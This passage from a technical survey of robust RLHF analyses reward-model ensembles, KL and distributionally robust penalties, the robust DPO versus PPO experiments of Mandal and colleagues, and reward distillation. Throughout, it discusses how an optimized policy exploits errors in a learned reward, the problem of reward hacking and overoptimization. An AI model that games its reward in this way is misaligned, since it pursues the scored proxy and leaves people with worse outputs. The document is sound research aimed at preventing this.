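| C at 3.5, 2 and 0.5 | 94% | 46% | 46% |
| C at 2, 2 and 2 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| C at 3.5, 2 and 0.5, then 3 added to all of the third member's scores | 94% | 94% | 99.7% |

The last row has the same comparison loss as the first, since Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix a member's overall level on a prompt. With 3 added to all its scores, the third member no longer gives C a lower score than the other members do. The members also appear to disagree more about A and B than about C, so the variance penalty falls mostly on the wrong responses. Developers can remove the offsets by shifting each member's scores so that some fixed response scores zero, but if they choose C, the disagreement about C moves to A and B.

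Each rule corresponds to a worst case over an ambiguity set of rewards. For the rule that uses the lowest member's score, the set contains every reward that lies between the lowest and highest members' scores on each response. If, for every response, at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, the policy's average lowest-member score is a lower bound on its true value. The worst case can use a different member for each response, which is more pessimistic than assuming that one member is right about all of them. Suppose one member scores response A at 1 and B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest-member reward is 0 for both responses, although a policy that chooses each half the time earns an average of 0.5 under either member.

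The variance penalty is a form of DRO in which the adversary reweights reward models instead of comparisons:

$$R_{\text{var}}=\min_{w:\,\sum_i w_i=1}\Big\{\sum_i w_iR_i+\frac{k}{4\lambda}\sum_i\big(w_i-\tfrac1k\big)^2\Big\}$$

The adversary moves weight toward the members with low scores and is penalized for moving away from equal weights. The weights can become negative, so the result can fall below every member's score. For example, scores of 5, 2 and −1 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, so the result at λ = 1 is 2 − 6 = −4. The penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

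All of these sets have zero width wherever the members agree. None of the rules changes anything in the second row of the table.

### Averaging more reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models works under certain conditions. They assume that n reward models are independent draws from the same distribution of training runs, that their scores are bounded, and that their expected score for every response equals the true reward. As n grows, the true value of the policy optimized against their average then approaches that of the policy optimized against the true reward. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many models.

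The proof has two steps. First, with r̂ for the learned reward and r* for the true one,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}[r^*]\big|\;\le\;\frac{W}{\beta}\,\mathrm{sd}(r^*)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}$$

where the standard deviation is under the reference policy. W bounds the factor by which optimization can multiply a response's reference probability, and it is at most e^{2B/β} for rewards between −B and B. Second, the mean squared error of an average of n independent, unbiased scores is 1/n times that of a single score.

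The constant in the first step grows very quickly as β shrinks. For B = 2, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies W/β by about 109 if W takes its largest value, so keeping the bound unchanged would take roughly 12,000 times as many models. The bound is a worst case and real losses may grow more slowly, but it doesn't rule out large losses for small ensembles under strong optimization.

The assumption that the scores are right on average is the more serious problem. If a thousand reward models give C scores scattered around 2, their average is close to 2, so the policy still gives C about 94%. Bradley–Terry training cannot guarantee the assumption for C, by the paper's own argument about groups that annotators never compare. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say they leave systematic bias to future work.

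Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when members share errors. In their simplest model, the error of member j on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all J members and the u_j are independent. The variance of the averaged score's error and the expected disagreement among members (the same variance that the uncertainty penalty uses) are

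$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding members reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each member. The shared part remains, and it doesn't appear in the members' disagreement. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members does better than two independent ones. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, the members differ only in the random starting values of the final scoring layer and in the order of the training data, so gaps and mistakes in the comparisons affect all of them.

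No statistic computed from the members' scores alone can separate true quality from an error that all members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that one can add any response-dependent amount to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error without changing any score. If three members each give C a score of 2, its true reward could be 2 with no error, or −1 with a shared error of 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as human judgments of C.

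The gold reward model in overoptimization experiments is such an outside source, but its scores are noisy. If the gold score equals true quality plus independent noise of variance τ², subtracting it from the members' scores adds τ² to the estimate of the shared error, because the same noise enters every member's estimated error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors would remove this bias, but two language models of the same family probably don't have independent errors.

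They also bound the quality lost when a system draws K candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected loss relative to the best candidate is at most 2√(2v log K), where v bounds the variance of the averaged error, including the shared part. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the bound by 41%.

### The KL penalty as an adversary on the reward

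The KL penalty gives some protection even when all reward models agree, because its ambiguity set comes from the reference policy. The last section stated the duality formula behind this, and the derivation is short. Let Δ(y) be an amount to subtract from the reward of response y, and let π_Δ be the policy proportional to π_ref·e^{Δ/β}. A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$0\le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\Delta)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]$$

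with equality when π_Δ = π. Rearranging, and choosing the Δ that attains equality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}$$

The last term is the adversary's penalty for lowering rewards by Δ, and it depends on how often the reference policy gives the response. At β = 0.5, the penalty for lowering only C's reward by 3 is 2.45 if the reference policy gives C a third of the time, but 0.17 if it gives C one time in a thousand. Because the adversary's penalty is small for rare responses, the KL penalty protects well against errors on rare responses and poorly against errors on common ones.

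The worst Δ for the policy that gives C 94% is β log(π/π_ref), which lowers C's reward by 0.52 and raises the rewards of A and B until all three equal 1.48. C's reward is actually overstated by 3, so the penalty guards against only a small part of the error. If the reference policy gave C a probability of 0.1% and split the rest between A and B, C's score of 2 would give it a probability of about 3% instead of 94%. A score of 5 would raise that to 93%. Responses missing from the comparisons are usually ones that the reference policy seldom writes, so the KL penalty is more useful than the example with equal probabilities suggests.

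Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a KL limit restricts how far the policy can exploit a faulty reward but does not repair it. The dual form shows that the penalty is a correction to the reward, but their objection still applies because this correction depends only on probabilities. An excellent response and a terrible one receive the same correction if they are equally rare and have the same learned score.

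### Rewards that correlate with the learned one

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define a set that also depends on the reference policy but gives different protection. It contains every reward that has a given correlation κ with the learned reward on responses drawn from the reference policy, along with a fixed mean and standard deviation there. They wrote the method for general reinforcement learning, where a policy takes many actions in sequence. For a single response to a prompt, the worst-case value of a policy, relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations of the true reward, is

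$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}$$

where r̃ is the learned reward rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and χ² is the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref − 1)². The worst reward for a response falls in proportion to the ratio π/π_ref, whereas the KL adversary lowers it only by the logarithm of that ratio. The difference is large for rare responses. For a policy that always gives a response of reference probability 0.001, χ² is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9.

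In the version of the example where the reference policy gives C one time in a thousand, the learned reward is wrong about C by 3 points. Its correlation with the true reward is still 0.90, because C hardly affects an average over reference responses. For a policy that always answers C, the formula gives a worst case of 5.8 standard deviations below the reference policy. This is also the true figure, which is unsurprising because only two rewards satisfy the constraints when there are three responses. A learned reward can therefore agree closely with the true reward on typical responses and still have very large errors on others, and the formula accounts for this. The formula requires a value for κ, which nobody can measure without the true reward. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the constraints do not limit that response's reward, so the worst case is unbounded.

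### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

The sets above all go with the same criterion, the policy's lowest average reward over the set. Wang and colleagues argue for minimizing the worst regret instead, meaning the largest gap between the policy and the best policy under the same reward. Their Wasserstein ball is over distributions of reward functions, unlike the balls over comparisons in robust reward training. Since a policy's average value depends only on the mean reward, the ball reduces, for each prompt, to the rewards whose absolute differences from the learned scores r̂_i sum to at most δ. This is an ℓ1 ball. For a policy with probabilities π_i, the two worst cases are

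$$\text{value: }\;\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,\qquad \text{regret: }\;\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

To lower the policy's value, the adversary uses the whole budget to reduce the reward of the most likely response. To increase its regret, the adversary uses the budget to raise the reward of the response with the largest r̂_i − δπ_i, which the policy gives too rarely.

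The policy that maximizes worst-case value splits its probability evenly among the k highest-scoring responses, with k chosen to maximize (the sum of the top k scores − δ)/k. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives each response i other than the top one probability max(r̂_i − t, 0)/δ and gives the rest to the top response. The threshold t is the solution of Σ max(r̂_i − t, 0) = δ, unless the gaps between the top score and the scores above t sum to more than δ. In that case, t is raised until those gaps sum to at most δ.

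With learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and δ = 1, the threshold is 0.4, and the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), no protection | 0 | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), best for value | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0), best for regret | 0.32 | 0.48 |

As δ grows, both solutions approach equal probability for every possible response, which for a language model would be random text. A growing KL penalty instead moves the policy back toward the reference policy. The training algorithm of Wang and colleagues applies the regret correction to responses sampled from the current policy rather than to every possible text. It can also increase δ as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows.

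Their main theoretical argument for regret is a rank-preservation theorem. It assumes that the learned scores are all different and that the true reward is an increasing function of the learned one, so the learned ranking is right even if the gaps are wrong. Under these assumptions, the regret policy has at least as high a true value as the value policy at the same δ. If the true rewards in the example are 3, 1 and 0, the regret policy earns 2.2 and the value policy 2.0. But the unprotected policy, which always gives the top response, earns 3, and it is at least as good as either robust policy whenever the ranking is right. The theorem therefore compares the two criteria where robustness is least needed. Their experiments also favour regret, with a learned reward that agreed with the gold model on 86% of pairs.

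With the unseen response C, the learned ranking is wrong and the comparison reverses. Suppose the learned scores are 2 for C, 0.405 for A and 0 for B, and δ = 3, which is just large enough to include the true rewards. The value policy gives each response a probability of one third and gets an expected true reward of −0.20, the same as the reference policy. The regret policy gives C a probability of 86% and gets −0.81. Its adversary targets responses that the policy may be neglecting, but C already has the highest score, so hedging against regret moves only 14% of the probability away from C, all to A.

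Wang and colleagues also compare bounds on regret under the true reward when the set allows larger errors on responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. Let μ(y) be the share of response y in that data, and suppose the set limits the μ-weighted sum of absolute errors to ε. For the value criterion, the bound is 2ε times the largest ratio π*(y)/μ(y), where π* is the best policy under the true reward. For the regret criterion, the numerator becomes the difference between π*(y) and π(y), where π is any policy that is optimal for some reward in the set. They point out that this difference can be small when the competing policies are similar, which makes the value bound looser.

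It can also be much larger. Suppose that A and B each make up 49% of the data and C makes up 2%, with ε = 0.06, just large enough for the set to include the 3-point error on C. The best policy always gives A, so the value bound is 0.24. The learned reward is also in the set, and its best policy always gives C, so the regret bound is 6, more than four times the range of true rewards. If any policy is allowed, the exact solutions give C 4% of the probability under the value criterion and 77% under the regret criterion. On this evidence, regret suits errors in the size of the gaps between well-compared responses, while worst-case value is safer when a response with almost no comparisons may have far too high a score.

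## A direct comparison of both routes on the same data

Mandal and colleagues trained models with their robust versions of both routes, using total-variation balls, the same preference data and the same tests. They concluded that robust DPO does better than robust PPO on test data unlike the training data, but for the smaller of their two models this holds on only one of the two test sets. The two routes also received very different amounts of policy training, so the gap may have little to do with robustness.

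### Models, data and tests

Most of the results are for Gemma 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. An appendix reports the same policy training with Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion. The training data come from Unified-Feedback, which merges several preference datasets. The team trained each reward model for two passes over 400,000 comparisons and DPO for one pass over the same number. PPO used 5,000 items, and its only information about preferences came from the reward model.

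The comparison used radii ρ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the two-stage route, both stages always used the same radius, so robust PPO with ρ = 0.4 trained against the reward model fitted with ρ = 0.4.

Each test uses fixed pairs of responses in which the better one is known, and the score is the percentage of pairs a model ranks correctly. Held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback measure performance on familiar data. The unfamiliar data are HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. RewardBench, a larger benchmark for reward models, adds 23 subsets in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

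### How much weight one comparison gets

The algorithm finds the worst-case weights within each small batch, which makes them very uneven. The reward models were trained on batches of 16 comparisons per processor. If the solver works on one such batch at ρ = 0.4, the six comparisons with the lowest loss get no weight, the seventh loses some of its weight, and the one with the highest loss gets 46% of the total, rising to 100% at ρ = 1.

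The model usually gets that comparison wrong. The ordinary reward model ranks 76.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, so at a similar accuracy in training, about 99% of batches of 16 would contain at least one error. Some of these errors will come from bad labels rather than hard cases.

A total-variation adversary moves the full ρ to the comparison with the highest loss, even if that loss is higher by only 0.001. When DPO training begins, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every comparison has the same loss, 0.69. The first weights are therefore arbitrary, and they stay nearly arbitrary until the losses spread out.

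### Robust reward models

The 2B reward models' average RewardBench score rises from 71.8 to 74.7 as ρ increases to 0.4, and is lower at larger ρ. Almost all of the gain is in reasoning, which has one subset of mathematics problems and six of programming problems. The code column below is the mean of those six.

| Radius ρ | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
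| 0 | 71.8 | 45.6 | 47.7 | 82.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.9 | 45.2 | 55.5 | 81.3 |
| 0.2 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 83.9 |
| 0.4 | 74.7 | 45.0 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| 0.6 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 82.7 |
| 0.8 | 73.3 | 44.7 | 66.2 | 82.5 |
| 1.0 | 73.4 | 41.7 | 70.9 | 81.8 |

Mathematics counts for about half of the reasoning score, and reasoning for a quarter of the average. A rise of 23.4 points in mathematics therefore adds about 2.9 points to the average. This accounts for the whole improvement at ρ = 0.4, with no net gain from the other 22 subsets. Mandal and colleagues single out reasoning as the most promising result, but the evidence for it comes only from the mathematics subset.

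Scores on that subset are also unstable. When the team removed one component dataset, hh-rlhf, from the training data, the ordinary reward model's mathematics score rose from 47.7 to 56.6. The robust model trained on the same reduced data with ρ = 0.4 scored 50.3.

Rerunning the same training can also change the results. The appendix has two ordinary reward models trained without hh-rlhf, one as the baseline for a total variation ball and one for a chi-squared ball. Ordinary training uses no ball, so the two differ only by chance and perhaps in which comparisons the team sampled. They average 73.6 and 73.0, and score 51.5 and 44.9 on one safety subset. The tables give one number per setting and no spread between runs, so a gain of half a point on the average, or of several points on a subset, could be noise.

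Some of the losses at large radii are far too big to be noise. With another component dataset removed (Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers), the average falls from 72.5 to 69.2 at ρ = 0.4 and to 51.8 at ρ = 0.6. On code it falls to about 23%, so the reward model prefers the wrong program in roughly three pairs out of four. There is no such collapse with the full data even at ρ = 1, and without hh-rlhf it begins only at ρ = 1. A radius that works well for one mixture of data can therefore severely degrade the reward model on a slightly different one.

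Robust training helps the reward model very little on the two smaller test sets. The ordinary 2B model scores 83.3 on HHH Alignment and 72.7 on MT-Bench. The robust model at ρ = 0.4, the best radius on RewardBench, scores 81.0 and 72.9.

### From the reward model to the policy

Mandal and colleagues tried two versions of robust PPO. Version A multiplies the rewards or advantages by the worst-case weights, where an advantage is how much better a response scored than PPO expected. Version B multiplies the policy's loss by those weights instead. The policy loss is proportional to the advantage, so the two versions should behave much alike, apart from side effects on the network that predicts the expected score. But at ρ = 0.8, version A scores 61.0 on MT-Bench and version B scores 51.9. They adopted version A because it did slightly better on these same test sets. The table lists results for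 version A and DPO as HHH Alignment / MT-Bench.

| Radius ρ | PPO, 2B | DPO, 2B | PPO, 7B | DPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2 / 59.8 | 69.0 / 61.2 | 42.1 / 31.3 | 75.5 / 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 68.1 / 64.7 | 69.0 / 62.1 | 57.4 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 67.1 / 59.8 | 69.0 / 62.6 | 52.3 / 57.0 | 78.7 / 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 68.1 / 60.4 | 66.7 / 67.0 | 37.0 / 44.3 | 80.6 / 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 69.0 / 59.8 | 68.5 / 67.2 | 34.3 / 28.1 | 80.1 / 71.9 |
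| 0.8 | 68.5 / 61.0 | 70.8 / 68.2 | 51.9 / 54.0 | 79.6 / 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 56.5 / 64.7 | 44.0 / 32.9 | 70.8 / 73.2 |

For the 2B model, robust PPO gains at most 2.8 points on HHH Alignment. On MT-Bench it gains 4.9 points at ρ = 0.1 and no more than 1.2 at any other radius. The HHH test probably had 216 pairs, since every reported percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 216. A 2.8-point gain would then be only six pairs. If two models disagree on one pair in ten, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points.

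Gains in the reward model did not reliably carry over to the policy. At ρ = 0.4 the reward model gained 23.4 points on mathematics, but the policy trained against it rose only from 14.1 to 15.2. At ρ = 0.1 the reward model gained just 7.8 points, but the policy rose by 24.2 to 38.3, which is still worse than chance. This jump accounts for the reported ten-point gain in PPO's reasoning score, and it comes with a loss of about four points on code.

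Every robust run in the PPO tables combines a robust reward model with robust PPO, and the only baseline combines an ordinary reward model with ordinary PPO. Without runs that make only one stage robust, we can't tell which stage produced the gains. The small HHH gain at ρ = 0.4 came with a reward model that did worse on HHH than the ordinary one, which hints that the gain came from robust PPO or from chance.

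### Does robust DPO beat robust PPO?

On MT-Bench with the 2B model, robust DPO is ahead of PPO at every radius except 0.1. On HHH Alignment, DPO is ahead at ρ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and PPO at 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Mandal and colleagues also report that DPO improves smoothly as the radius grows. This is roughly right for MT-Bench until ρ = 0.8, but on HHH Alignment the score stays at 69.0, dips, rises to 70.8 and then drops to 56.5. DPO's largest gain there is 1.8 points, or four of 216 pairs, which is smaller than PPO's largest gain.

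With the 7B model, DPO scores far higher than PPO on every test, and its gains from robust training are more convincing. HHH Alignment rises from 75.5 to 80.6 at ρ = 0.4, a difference of 11 pairs, and MT-Bench rises by about five points. But the comparison with PPO is not very informative, because ordinary PPO scores 36.8 on held-out data from its own training distribution. A policy that ranks such pairs worse than chance either came from a failed run or is a poor fit for the test. Robust PPO at ρ = 0.1 raises the score to 48.4, still below chance.

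The comparison was unlikely to be fair because the training budgets differed so much. DPO was trained on 400,000 comparisons in about five hours, while PPO was trained on 5,000 items in about ten minutes. The penalty strength β also differed, at 0.1 for DPO and 0.02 for PPO, so the same reward margin requires a shift in log-odds five times as large under PPO.

One appendix table compares the two methods on a more equal budget, with RewardBench results for DPO trained on 20,000 comparisons and PPO trained on 5,000 items. Ordinary DPO averages 50.3 and ordinary PPO 48.7. Up to ρ = 0.6, the robust versions stay within two points of each other, and PPO is ahead at 0.1 and 0.4. DPO has a larger lead only at 0.8 and above, reaching 57.0 against 50.2 at ρ = 1. DPO's clear advantage at moderate radii, where most users would set ρ, disappears when it has less training data.

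### What accuracy means for a policy

A reward model gives each response a score, so ranking a pair is straightforward. For policies on RewardBench, Mandal and colleagues counted a pair as correct when the policy gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. This is a common way to evaluate DPO models, but DPO's implicit reward, as Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* also define it, measures a response's probability relative to the reference policy. With m for the implicit margin, the raw comparison is

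$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{m}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is set before any preference training, and it can be large. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so each additional token lowers it. Suppose the better answer is 20 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of about 0.37. The reference policy's log-odds are then about −20. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.847, which is correct for a 70/30 split among raters, adds only 8.5. The policy therefore fails the test even though it has learned the preference exactly. It would need a margin above 2 to pass.

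The RewardBench results suggest that this happens often. On pairs where the right choice is to refuse a dangerous request, ordinary PPO and ordinary DPO (with 20,000 comparisons) both score 6%, whereas the ordinary reward models in the appendix get about three quarters right. The two policies also have identical scores on six of the 23 subsets, though they were trained with different algorithms and data. The most likely reason is that both still rank most pairs as the reference policy did. The tables don't include the reference policy's own scores, so they don't show how much of each score was there before training.

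Preference accuracy also cannot detect overoptimization, because the policy generates no text during the test. When choosing β for PPO, the team monitored scores from a gold reward model and picked values at which those scores improved somewhat, but they did not use gold scores to compare the final models.

Robust DPO also improves accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, from 60.9 to 65.6 for the 2B model, which protection against distribution shift doesn't explain. Ordinary DPO already minimizes the average loss on that distribution, so with enough training the robust version should not reach a lower average loss there. It could still be more accurate, because accuracy and loss are different measures. A single pass over the data may also leave ordinary DPO well short of its optimum, and focusing on hard comparisons could speed up learning. Either explanation would account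 for some of the gains on unfamiliar data too.

### Prompt shift or bad luck

Mandal and colleagues want a model that still performs well when the prompts change. But their uncertainty ball contains distributions over whole comparisons, so the adversary can put extra weight on an odd label as easily as on a difficult prompt.

Suppose a model exactly fits the two prompts from the theory of robust DPO, the contested one with a 70/30 split and the clear one with a 95/5 split. Averaged over raters, the loss is 0.61 on the contested prompt and 0.20 on the clear one. An adversary who can only change the mix of prompts would make the contested prompt more common. An adversary who picks single comparisons would, as before, pick the rare dissenting label on the clear prompt, where the loss is 3.0, against at most 1.2 on the contested prompt. Training then gives the most weight to a label that may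 be a misclick, on the prompt that least needs more training.

In reinforcement learning, sampling responses causes the same problem. The robust objective weights each prompt by its average value over all the responses the policy might give, but PPO normally draws one response per prompt and uses its score to estimate that average. Suppose that prompt difficulty and the quality of responses to a given prompt are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of eight sampled scores is then about 2 below the mean, and on average half of this shortfall is due to the prompt and half to an unlucky response. Averaging four responses per prompt would raise the prompt's share to 80%. Weights based on advantages would do worse than weights based on rewards, because an advantage already has the prompt's expected score subtracted, which leaves mostly sampling noise.

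Weighting single responses makes training risk-averse. Suppose the policy can answer a prompt in a cautious style that always scores 0.5, or in a bolder style that scores 1 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 otherwise. The bolder style averages 0.7 and is better under any mix of prompts. If the adversary can also move a probability of 0.2 from good responses to bad ones, the bolder style averages only 0.4, and training favors the cautious one. Some developers may want that, but it is a different goal from handling new prompts.

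The reweighting might also slow down overoptimization. The adversary takes weight away from the highest scores first, so in a batch of eight at ρ = 0.4 the three best-scoring responses contribute nothing to the policy update. Some of those would be responses that the reward model overrates, but the reweighting would also ignore responses that deserve their scores. The study tests only fixed pairs, so it cannot show whether the reweighting slows down overoptimization.

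### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive comparison needs six arms trained on the same preference data and prompts. Four pair an ordinary or robust reward model with ordinary or robust PPO, and the other two are ordinary and robust DPO. The two arms with only one robust stage would show whether the gain comes from the reward model or from PPO. Under ideal conditions, a robust reward model followed by ordinary PPO should match robust DPO, so the gap between these two arms would measure how far real training departs from that equivalence.

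The policies should answer kinds of prompts that were left out of the training data, such as all the programming questions. A stronger reward model not used in training could judge the answers, with people checking a sample. Since PPO and DPO move away from the reference policy at different speeds, the arms should be compared at equal KL divergence from it rather than at equal β. Each arm needs several training runs, and the radius should be chosen on separate validation prompts. A test on fixed pairs could still be useful, but it would need about 4,000 pairs to reduce the standard error of a difference to half a percentage point if two models disagree on one pair in ten.

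Two small additions would show whether gains come from robustness to prompt shift or from luck. The first is to draw several responses per prompt and compute the weights from their average loss. If the gains come from prompt robustness, they should grow. The second is a control that computes the worst-case weights as usual and then shuffles them within the batch, so that they are just as uneven but unrelated to the loss. Any gain that remains after shuffling does not come from guarding against the worst case.

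## Experiments with shifted or mislabelled preferences

Another way to test robustness is to alter the preference data in a known way, train on the result and measure how much worse the policy becomes. Several teams have done this for robust forms of DPO, using other direct methods as baselines. None of them ran reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the altered data, so their results mostly help in choosing between forms of DPO. Reward distillation comes closest to comparing the two approaches, because it adds an explicit reward model to training that otherwise looks like DPO.

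### Random flips and systematic shifts

Random label flips are much easier to withstand than some other alterations, because the majority preference stays the same at any flip rate below one half. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, and a researcher flips each label with probability 0.4. The share of labels favouring A falls to 0.54, and the best margin falls from 0.847 to 0.16. With unlimited data, a policy trained at β = 0.1 still gives A 83% of the time. The flips weaken the signal, and they do harm mainly because some majorities come out wrong in a finite dataset, which often has only one label per pair.

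A systematic shift does not average out with more data. If shorter answers win too often in a dataset, collecting more of the same data only increases the model's confidence that short answers are better. In theory, both methods respond identically to shifted and mislabelled preferences, so any difference between them must come from imperfect training.

### Matching a reward model's margins offline

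*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness that DPO has even when every label is correct. If each pair has one label and the model can fit each pair separately, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite margin is best. A larger β slows this growth but does not stop it. The loss also reaches its minimum for any policy that gives the rejected responses no probability and the preferred ones a little, even if nearly all the probability goes to responses outside the data.

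One analysis uses a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently of the others. In an example with a three-word vocabulary, the preferred response is "clear short" and the rejected one is "vague short". Each of the nine possible two-word responses starts with a probability of 11%. Training raises the score of "clear", lowers that of "vague" and leaves that of "short" unchanged. The probability of the preferred response rises to about 16.5% and then falls. By the time the preferred response is 400 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability is 4.5%, while "clear clear", which nobody judged, has a probability of 90%.

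Their remedy is to train a reward model on the comparisons first and then make the policy reproduce its margins. The loss is a squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms are the reward model's margin, and the last is the policy's implied margin, as in DPO. With a reward margin of 0.847 and β = 0.1, the policy should shift the log-odds between the two responses by 8.47. Shifts of 12 and 4.94 give the same loss, whereas DPO's loss would be lower for the larger shift if the label favoured the same response as the shift.

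If the training pairs cover every prompt and response, the policy with the smallest distillation loss is the exact solution of the second stage of the two-stage route. This is because the optimal policy for the reward has zero loss on every pair, and any policy with zero loss must have the same odds between all responses, so it is the same policy. Distillation can therefore replace reinforcement learning without generating any text during training. This stage also needs no labels, so developers can use any pairs that the reward model can score. The reward model can be larger than the policy.

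In their experiments, however, the team reused the comparisons that had trained the reward model. Response C from the earlier example would not appear in any of those pairs, so the loss would not constrain its probability. Distillation in this form limits how far the policy shifts probability between judged responses, but like DPO it relies on the network generalizing sensibly to unjudged ones.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO designed to be more robust, is the special case in which every preferred response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one a reward of 0. Fisch and colleagues point out that, with this fixed target, adding evidence that response A beats response C can shrink A's lead over C. If the data contain the preferences A over B and B over C, IPO can fit a margin of 1 for each, which puts A ahead of C by 2. Adding the comparison A over C, also with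 a target of 1, shrinks the first two margins to 2/3 and A's lead over C to 4/3. A reward model avoids this because its margin between A and C is always the sum of the other two.

### Pessimism over a family of reward models

A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also define a version with a set S of plausible reward models:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r_i\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_i]\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

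Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes the arbitrary offsets between members.

They simplify the problem with a theorem that says one can take the optimal policy for each reward model in the set and pick the one with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from the usual penalty. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, so the theorem holds if the set also contains the mixtures of its members, but a finite list of reward models does not contain them. For the earlier pair of reward models, one scoring A at 1 and B at 0 and the other the reverse, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the theorem selects a policy that gives one of the responses 73% of the time. That policy's worst-case objective is −0.34, while the reference policy's is 0.

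The loss they train with has two parts:

$$\min_{r_i\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

In each batch, the policy has to match only the reward model it is already closest to. The KL term grows large when the policy nearly stops giving responses that the reference policy often gives, so it counteracts the collapse in the bag-of-words example. The term also has an effect when S holds one reward model, because the policy can then end up with a reward slightly different from the target if that keeps it closer to the reference policy.

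Adding the same term to the ordinary DPO loss gives pessimistic DPO, whose loss is minimized at a finite margin. For a single comparison that A won, with equal reference probabilities, β = 1 and γ = 0.01, the best policy gives A 99.5% of the time, while under the ordinary loss it would always give A. In a training run on length-biased data, the term slowed both the fall in the probability of preferred responses and the drift from the reference policy.

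### The length experiment

The experiment uses the TL;DR dataset, in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on the human judgments, called it the oracle, and relabelled every pair with it. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then picked training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary wins 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. The oracle also scored the final policies' summaries of test posts, so it served as the gold reward model.

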